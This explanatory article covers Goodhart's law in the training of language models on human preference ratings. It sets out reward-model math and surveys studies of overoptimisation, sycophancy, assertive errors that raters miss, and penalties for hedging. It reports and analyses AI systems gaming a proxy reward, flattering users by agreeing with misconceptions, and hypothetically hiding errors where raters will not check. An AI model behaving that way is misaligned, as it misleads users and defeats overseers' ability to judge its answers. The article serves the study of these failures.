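# Goodhart's law and human preference ratings: how training for approval can lower the priority of truth

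## What is Goodhart's law, and how do ratings come to stand in for truth?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a less reliable guide once people use it as a target. It comes from monetary economics, and researchers now apply it to the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models partly on people's judgements of which answer is better. These judgements partly reflect truth, because people usually mark down an answer when they can spot an error in it, but tone, length, confidence and agreement can also affect their ratings. Training hard for approval may therefore lower the priority of truth. This worry covers three separate claims that people often confuse: that truth improves more slowly than persuasiveness, that truth gets worse, and that the model stops reporting what it has grounds to believe. Evidence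 for one claim is not automatically evidence for the others.

### The law and its wording

Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, made the original remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. In the early 1970s, central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank picked the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unattributed account in Goodhart's voice posted on a central-banking blog, adds that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. According to Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Goodhart originally said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control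 purposes".

Most people know the law in a later form, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave in 1997 when writing about audit and examinations in British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (the wording appears in a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, *Goodhart's Law*). Her version is easier to remember. It is also stronger, because it covers any measure without qualification, whereas Goodhart said that a statistical relationship will *tend* to collapse.

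The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at a parallel law independently, and arguably earlier. It appears in Campbell (1976), *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a version of which he presented in Hungary in 1974. The law, as reprinted in Campbell (2011), is that the more heavily officials rely on a social indicator for their decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His clearest example is an experiment in Texarkana in which outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose, and they turned out to be teaching the answers to the specific questions on the final test. The contractors defended themselves by pointing out, correctly, that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell thought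 such tests were a fair indicator of learning under ordinary teaching, but once the score became the goal, it stopped indicating what pupils knew, and the teaching got worse.

Neither Goodhart nor Campbell offered much proof. According to the account of the Sydney remark, it was a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, and Campbell described his own evidence as mostly anecdotal. Goodhart's law is best read as a warning about where trouble is likely, and experiments are needed to find out how far it holds for language models.

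### Why a language model needs a proxy

A developer who wants true answers would ideally score every answer for truth and train on the scores. In some fields a program can come close to this by checking a calculation or running code against tests. No such program exists for most open questions, such as whether a summary of a court case is fair or whether a worrying symptom needs a doctor. A person can, however, read two answers and say which they prefer, and this is much easier than writing a good answer from scratch. In the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert gives that difference as a core reason why training on preferences works. The preference rating then serves as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they actually want.

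Ratings suit questions of taste best, such as which of two poems is better, but developers collect ratings on taste and fact together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the prompts used to collect its ratings, 46% asked the model to generate text and about 15% asked it to answer a question. The same raters judged both stories and factual answers, making the same kind of choice for each.

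### From next-word prediction to a reward score

Training starts with next-word prediction, in which the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). This objective favours whatever people tend to write, true or not. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, developers want the model to be aware of it but not to assert it in half of its answers. For example, the training text contains both the proverb that lightning never strikes the same place twice and the meteorology that contradicts it, and next-word prediction alone does not settle which of them the model should give to someone who asks.

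The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test, and they wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts.

The fine-tuned model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and raters say which they prefer. Each comparison yields a preference pair, with one chosen and one rejected answer. OpenAI collected comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. With these pairs developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. To get from choices to numbers they assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

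P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Say A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters would pick A 73 times out of 100. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices in the data as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B.

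The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so there is no score above which an answer counts as true. The data are also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives. When both answers are false, raters still pick one, and the reward model learns from that comparison as it does from any other.

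The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read anything at this point: the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used here carried no human labels. The usual objective is to maximise

average reward score − β × (distance from the starting model)

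where the starting model is the one that came out of SFT. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. With β set at 0.1, an answer that training has made 100 times likelier incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 points, and has to earn at least that much in extra reward to be worth it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. A smaller β means more optimisation pressure, that is, a stronger push towards high-scoring answers and away from the model's original ones. Truth has no term of its own in this objective. It enters through the score, so far as the score reflects it,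 and through whatever inclination to say true things the starting model already had.

The recipe worked very well by the standard of approval. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the untuned GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Whether those answers were true has to be measured separately.

Two alternatives to RLHF use the same preference pairs. One, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues showed mathematically that DPO optimises the same penalised objective as RLHF, where the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one serves as the reward score.

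In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model itself doesn't change. A larger N means more optimisation pressure, since the answer is chosen from more candidates.

Newer recipes add training on mathematics, code and similar tasks, in which a program checks the result and supplies the reward. Developers also use other AI models to make some of the preference judgements. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown outside the companies. For open-ended answers that no program can check, the training signal still has to come from human or AI preferences.

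### Paid annotators and users

Paid annotators follow written instructions. They typically see two answers side by side, often to a question someone else asked, and mark which is better and by how much. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT included several pages on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*. Training then discards much of the detail in the raters' judgements. Early work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used an eight-point scale without ties, but the reward model learned only which answer the rater preferred. A reward model trained this way gets the same signal whether a rater rejected an answer for a dangerous factual error or for a clumsy sentence.

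A user who presses thumbs-up supplies even less information, just one bit about one answer, with no instructions and no second answer to compare. They quite possibly asked the question because they did not know the answer, and they may have a stake in hearing a particular one. Having asked the question can sometimes make the user a better judge than an annotator, as when they run a piece of code and see it fail. On a medical or historical question, the thumbs-up more likely records how satisfying the answer was to read. Annotators can also rate answers this way, especially when they write the prompts themselves. Lambert mentions an open question, which he traces to the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether one person should write a prompt and another rate the answers, so that the ratings do not reward agreement with the asker.

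Developers use both sources. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT with a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In either case, the model learns the preferences of particular people in a particular setting. Ouyang and colleagues say that their own method fitted the model to the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to human values in general.

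### Truthful, honest, calibrated, sycophantic

Suppose a user writes, "Lightning never strikes the same place twice, does it?" It does, and tall towers attract strikes repeatedly.

Truthfulness is the extent to which a model's statements are true. The reply "It does, and tall towers show it" is truthful, regardless of how the model produced it. Honesty is the extent to which the statements match what the model internally treats as true. If a model has absorbed the proverb as fact, the reply "No, it never does" is honest but false. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The reply "It probably does, I'm about 90% sure" is calibrated if the model is right nine times in ten across all the questions on which it claims 90% confidence, so a single answer cannot show calibration. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users when the facts show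 they are wrong, as in "Exactly, and well remembered!"

A model may endorse the proverb out of ignorance or sycophancy, and a rater who sees only the text may be unable to tell which. A simple test is to ask the question again without the user's opinion. If the model now answers correctly, its earlier agreement probably came from the user's hint rather than ignorance. The cause affects the remedy, because better information can help a mistaken model but will do little for one that already has the right answer and withholds it.

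### The chain of proxies

Suppose a rater has to choose between the correction and the compliment. The correction is accurate, but the rater can only judge by what they believe, and some raters believe the proverb. Even a rater who knows the proverb is false may choose the compliment because it seems friendlier and the error seems harmless. The reward model then has to predict such choices from a limited sample. According to Lambert, its single score must reflect helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's own psychology and culture. He calls the reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

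Truth is therefore linked to the reward score through the rater's belief about what is true and then the rater's choice. Each link may hold well enough in ordinary use, just as money and national income moved together before the central banks chose their targets, but it can weaken under the pressure of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) write in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that because the reward model is an imperfect proxy, optimising its score too far can reduce performance on the real objective. RLHF and best-of-N optimise for the score and DPO optimises for the recorded choices, and the ratings behind all three contain no more information about truth than the raters could recognise.

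## Why does optimising a proxy separate it from its goal?

The argument that approval can crowd out truth has five steps:

1. Raters notice fluency, confidence and agreement with their own views at almost no cost, just by reading the answer.
2. They notice truth only in part, because checking a claim takes time and knowledge that they often lack.
3. Their ratings therefore rise with persuasive features as well as with truth.
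4. Training favours whatever goes with high ratings, regardless of why the raters gave them.
5. Persuasive features can therefore displace accuracy as the thing that training actually optimises.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about people, which experiments can test. Step 4 follows from the training objective. Step 5 is only a claim about what *can* happen. Raters notice some truth, and training favours that too, so truth could rise, stall or fall, depending on how truth and persuasiveness are correlated in the answers a model can give.

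### Picking the best of 16 answers

Suppose best-of-N sampling picks the highest-rated of 16 answers to a question. Each answer has a degree of truth T and a degree of persuasiveness S. Across the candidates, both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rater responds to both but gives persuasiveness twice the weight:

rating = T + 2S

The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the best answer raises the rating by that much. The share that goes to truth depends on the covariance between truth and the rating:

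average change in T = 1.77 × cov(T, rating) / sd(rating)

If ρ is the correlation between T and S, then cov(T, rating) is 1 + 2ρ, cov(S, rating) is 2 + ρ, and the variance of the rating is 5 + 4ρ. When T and S are independent, ρ is 0 and the rating's standard deviation is √5, or 2.24. Truth then rises by 1.77 × 1/2.24 = 0.79, and persuasiveness rises by twice that, 1.58. When ρ is −0.6, the standard deviation is 1.61. Truth then falls by 1.77 × 0.2/1.61 = 0.22, while persuasiveness rises by 1.53. The rater still judges the selected answer to be much better than a random candidate, but on average it is less true.

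| Correlation between T and S | Change in truth | Change in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +1.33 | +1.67 |
| 0 | +0.79 | +1.58 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +1.53 |
| −0.6 | −0.22 | +1.53 |

Truth falls when 1 + 2ρ is negative, so when the correlation ρ is below −0.5. (A theorem on sycophancy depends on the same kind of covariance.) If raters give truth a weight of a and persuasiveness a weight of b, truth falls when ρ is below −a/b. Because a correlation can't be lower than −1, truth cannot fall in this model if raters give it at least as much weight as persuasiveness. The threshold rises if the candidates differ less in truth than in persuasiveness. Halving the spread in truth, for example, raises it from −0.5 to −0.25.

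Truth and persuasiveness can conflict for several reasons. Length is limited, so in a 150-word answer every qualification takes space from a vivid example or a reassuring sentence. Some true answers are unwelcome, such as telling a user that their business plan is unsound. On questions that nobody can settle, an accurate answer has to admit doubt, and a confident guess may read better. These reasons don't apply to simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, and on many ordinary questions truth and persuasiveness are probably positively correlated, since people who know a subject tend to explain it well. The trade-off may therefore be confined to certain kinds of question, and an average over all questions could hide it.

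In this calculation, truth improves more slowly than persuasiveness when the two are independent, and gets worse when their correlation is below −0.5. The calculation doesn't show whether a model stops reporting what it has grounds to believe, because T describes the answers, not anything inside the model.

The formula also cannot explain why quality often rises and then falls in experiments. Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 256 raises the factor from 1.77 to about 2.8, and every change in the table grows in proportion. Truth therefore either keeps rising or keeps falling as candidates are added.

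### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, which often occur together.

In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise. A hurried rater overrates some answers by chance, so the top-rated answer out of a hundred is probably both good and overrated. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, an answer's expected lead in quality over the average is its lead in ratings multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, an answer rated two points above average is expected to be one point better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, since higher ratings still indicate higher quality on average. The independent case above has this structure, with persuasiveness as the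 noise.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes answers into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose raters compared answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were usually more complete. A reward model may learn that longer is better, and training against it may then produce 2,000-word answers, even though longer answers aren't better at that length. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

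An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can produce a rise and then a fall. A model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time, with true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature on which the bad answer scores very highly. The resulting rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the good answer ranks above the mediocre one, but the rare bad answer ranks above both. Applying best-of-N to these numbers, average acceptability rises from 0.74 for a single draw to 0.84 for the best of 4. It then drops to 0.76 for the best of 16 and 0.47 for the best of 100, because the bad answer is selected whenever it appears, and a hundred draws include it 87% of the time.

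Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. Careful writers tend to get medical facts right and to cite sources, so raters reasonably trust answers with citations. If training teaches a model to add citations, its ratings go up but its answers are no more accurate.

In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. The Texarkana contractors who taught the answers to the final test are a human example. For rated answers, the equivalent would be a model that can tell which claims a rater is likely to check and confines its errors to the others. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their results might not apply to models capable of them.

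### Measuring overoptimisation

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation, in which optimising a proxy too far makes the true objective stop improving or fall, but measuring it takes many human judgements. Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human raters. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

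The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

α reflects how fast the gold score improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held up to N = 60,000. They attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart alone would never make the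 gold score fall.

Larger proxies trained on more comparisons held up better under optimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The larger of the two language models tested did not overoptimise more than the smaller one. Penalising distance had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers suspect this result depends on their settings.

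As Lambert explains in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, an overoptimised model gets better at the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy no longer matches what users want. He describes the typical result as long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

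One of the sample questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, the top answer was a sentence about tornadoes, with a far higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. Among 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which was wrong but had a slightly higher gold score than "A sponge". Single questions are noisy, but this one illustrates a limit of the design that Gao and colleagues acknowledge, which is that the gold score is itself a prediction of human ratings. Their experiment measured how far a learned copy departs from the ratings it imitates, and could not detect a gap between those ratings and the truth. An answer that would have fooled the original raters may well get higher scores from both models.

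### What later experiments added

Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise Reddit posts using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. Many runs with weak penalties for moving away reached their highest quality after a quarter of the training data. Smaller models relied more on length, a feature that is easy to learn. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or no decline under one of the three methods.

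Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the highest achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so the 500-fold increase in data across this range raises it by only about 40%. The experimental results fitted this closely, although a plain logarithm did almost as well for the smallest proxy. They conclude that optimising against a reward model resembles choosing among normally distributed values with noisy feedback, which gives some support to the simple picture behind the 16-answer example.

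A judge's accuracy on a fixed test does not reliably predict how well it will work as a training target. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes LLM judges that were trained to compare short stories and then used to train story-writing models. The gold standard was a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold standard more often on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, judges that gave only a verdict produced the better writer, as measured by the gold judge's ratings at their peak. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. A plausible explanation is that a fixed test contains none of the new stories that optimisation produces. In one case, 94% of the stories from the peak of training opened with the same line. Another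 judge did not clearly favour either group of writers, so the ranking may be peculiar to this gold standard.

None of these experiments used truth as the goal. *Better Call Reward* (2026) comes closer, because it trained a legal-reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its answers and also measured a true reward that tracked correctness. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed around zero. The model got better at looking right without becoming more or less accurate. This is an extreme case because the proxy gave correctness no weight, and human raters usually give it some.

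### Rare answers with enormous scores

The standard protection against overoptimisation is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward into true quality plus an error, and found that whether the penalty works depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. A normally distributed error, for example, is light-tailed.

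Suppose the error in an answer's reward has a heavy-tailed distribution, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t points. The starting model then produces an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a billion answers. If training raises that to once in a hundred, the average reward rises by at least 10 points. The divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15, because 99 answers in 100 are the same as before, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.015 points. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 1,000 would be so improbable that the same shift would incur a penalty of about 500 points.

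Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some models can achieve arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. If true quality is light-tailed, these models are no better than the starting model. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart, although quality does not fall below its original level. The theorem shows only that such models exist, and training may not find them.

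However, relaxing the penalty makes quality grow without bound if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed with no upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find that the outcome depends on the error's tail in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. With normally distributed errors, they find only a weak form of Goodhart's law. But if the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, then among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a worse result.

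Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would score exceptionally high. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 to the divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward. They could not search all possible text, but on this evidence catastrophic Goodhart is not a serious problem for these models.

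But light-tailed errors should not have produced the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. According to Kwa and colleagues, the likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. Even errors that average out to zero can cause a decline if they are larger for some answers than for others. If raters judge very good and very bad answers perfectly but middling ones erratically, then under strong selection nearly all the highest-rated answers will be middling, because only those can be greatly overrated. Training could similarly favour plausible half-truths if raters find them harder to judge than plain facts or plain nonsense.

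### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also omit part of the goal, rather than add error to it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. A person cares about several attributes, the proxy counts only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best balance is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, each reaches about 7.1, and the total is 14.1 even if the other two fall no lower than zero. In their simulation, overall value rose at first, levelled off and then dropped, whichever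 two attributes they put in the proxy.

As long as the system devotes resources to an attribute that the proxy ignores, it can raise its score by moving them to one that the proxy counts. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute therefore ends at its minimum. The result may still be better than the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it eventually becomes worse, by an arbitrarily large amount, under two conditions. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing returns on the resources it uses. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

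For a rated answer, the scarce resource might be length or the reader's attention. Raters give truth some weight, so the result applies most directly to the aspects of truth they cannot see, such as whether a cited study supports the claim or whether the answer omits an important exception. The conclusion about unlimited losses applies less well, because a single answer can only be so false.

### When a proxy stays harmless

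It is almost impossible to guarantee that optimising a proxy, by any method or amount, will never work against the goal. As Aouad and colleagues recount, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, trivial cases aside, this guarantee holds only if the proxy and the goal rank all possible policies in the same order. A policy here is a model's whole way of answering. Ratings will never meet that standard, but weaker conditions may be enough in practice.

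In the 16-answer example, selection cannot reduce truth on average if raters give truth at least as much weight as persuasiveness and the answers vary as much in truth as in persuasiveness. A programmer who runs each piece of code before rating it probably comes close to meeting these conditions. So does a rater with a reliable reference work open, on questions it covers.

The effect of optimising an imperfect proxy also depends on the agent's capabilities. Under what Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy call Goldilocks' law in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the proxy can make things better if those capabilities are sufficiently constrained, but a sufficiently capable agent pursuing it brings about a catastrophe. This is a theorem about an idealised agent, and it gives no safe stopping point for a particular language model. Aouad and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb,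 that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since faster growth risks overoptimisation.

Selecting only mildly for a high proxy score does not help if the proxy overrates a poor answer that the model already gives often. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example in which a model's answers have an average true reward of 0.31. If the proxy overrates rare, poor answers, mild selection raises the true reward to 0.68, but strong selection then lowers it towards 0.10. If the overrated poor answer is already common, the true reward falls from the start. A popular misconception would be such an answer, since the model has often read it and raters often believe it.

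Some errors in a proxy reward are harmless however strongly training optimises it. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), training generally does not make an answer more likely if its proxy reward is below the model's initial average. If that average is 5 and raters score a bad answer at 1 when it deserves 2, the error hardly matters. But an error does matter when the underrated answer is the best one available, such as an unwelcome truth that raters mark down, because training then steers the model away from the answer it should favour.

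Developers can also change the proxy during optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a proxy made up of the attributes people currently care about most does increase overall value, as long as the system makes only small changes and wastes no resources. Developers then have to update the proxy before the system has moved too far. For ratings, this would mean collecting new judgements on the model's latest answers and asking raters to look for whatever has recently been getting worse, which they can do only if they are able to notice it.

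## What do people reward when they compare answers?

The 16-answer example used hypothetical raters who give persuasiveness twice the weight of truth. Researchers have estimated real raters' weights in two ways. Some analyse existing comparisons to identify the features that the chosen answers share. Others change one feature of an answer, such as its tone, and measure how the ratings change.

### Agreement and truthfulness in one dataset

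Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes the probability that people choose an answer when all the other features are equal. On comparisons held back for testing, the regression predicted the crowdworkers' choices 71.3% of the time. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time.

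No single feature dominated. Agreement with the user's beliefs had the largest effect, raising an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%. An authoritative tone came next, followed by empathy, relevance and then truthfulness. The exact order is uncertain. Agreement always stayed near the top when the analysis left out parts of the data or some of the features, but an authoritative tone sometimes overtook it.

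Other things being equal, raters therefore preferred more truthful answers. But the effects of persuasive features add up. On these estimates, raters would usually prefer an answer that agrees with the user and sounds authoritative over one whose only advantage is that it is more truthful.

The estimate for truthfulness may be too low, because it relies on GPT-4's labels for which answer was more truthful, and labelling mistakes tend to make a feature look less important than it is. The regression also gives agreement with the user a single weight, whether the user is right or wrong, so it can't show how raters treat agreement with a mistake.

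### Corrections against well-written errors

To test this, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as that Georgia grows more peaches than any other US state (California grows the most). A user states each misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared three kinds of reply: a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right", a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that argued for the misconception. They chose each sycophantic reply from 4,096 versions by best-of-N sampling, to make it as convincing as possible.

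They then scored all the replies with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The sycophantic reply beat the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This probably says as much about explanations as about truth, since a bare correction gives the user very little. The explained correction usually beat the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time. (The researchers measured difficulty by how likely Claude 2 considered the misconception to be true.)

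Crowdworkers also chose between the explained correction and the sycophantic reply, with five people judging each pair. They usually picked the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They were told not to look anything up, and were judging someone else's mistake. A user who holds the misconception might be more reluctant to choose the correction.

The design favoured the false replies, because only they had been selected from thousands of attempts. The results therefore show how raters respond to unusually persuasive errors. Such errors may be rare in ordinary answers, but strong optimisation pressure could make them more common.

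### Confident answers and missed errors

Raters who can look things up still miss many errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told crowdworkers to use Wikipedia or Google to check the facts in each answer. Five language models wrote the answers, which were summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models had hidden instructions to write some answers cautiously and others assertively. The researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

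| Tone of the answers | Marked as containing a factual error by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in them. Crowdworkers flagged errors a little over half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. Cautious answers were more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers had designed the experiment, so they were not neutral judges, but bias is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

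In an earlier part of the project, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 answers and a different group rated them for overall quality from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Since crowdworkers miss most factual errors, this small effect could mean either that raters don't mind them or that they don't see them.

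General impressions also affected judgements of fact. To test attention, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a completely different request. Crowdworkers marked these answers as factually wrong more often, although irrelevance doesn't make an answer's facts less accurate. A poor overall impression seems to lower an answer's accuracy rating, and an assertive tone may similarly raise it undeservedly.

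Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. Good answers may simply sound more assured, so this doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. But at the same level of rated quality, answers from Cohere's Command 52B were less assertive than those from Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, and the models differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

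### The penalty for doubt

Raters seem to dislike expressions of doubt without particularly wanting claims of certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure". Hedged text was chosen 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text that expressed certainty. But plain text also did better than text that expressed certainty, by 9%.

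These comparisons do not account for whether the hedged answers were correct. Some of the penalty could be deserved, because a writer who hedges may know less, and a hedge on an easy question is unhelpful. The penalty is a problem for calibration when the doubt is justified.

Zhou and colleagues found a much larger penalty in an open reward model trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, with replies that began in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements of certainty 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements would mean that raters prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. Raters in the datasets showed a much weaker preference, although those texts covered many other subjects.

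Readers are more likely to rely on an answer when it leaves out doubt. In another of the team's experiments, 25 people saw trivia questions about little-known capitals, along with the opening words of a model's answer, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on about 90% of answers that began with a plain statement, the same as for answers that began with an expression of certainty. When the answer began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A model that stops hedging will therefore sound certain to most readers, even if its answers never express certainty.

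### Length

Raters also tend to prefer longer answers. This can be reasonable, since a longer answer often contains more information. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this tendency in three datasets, and it was modest in all of them. Always guessing that the longer answer won would be right 55.7% of the time for human comparisons of answers to general questions (WebGPT), 59.6% for upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and 63.1% for artificially generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD).

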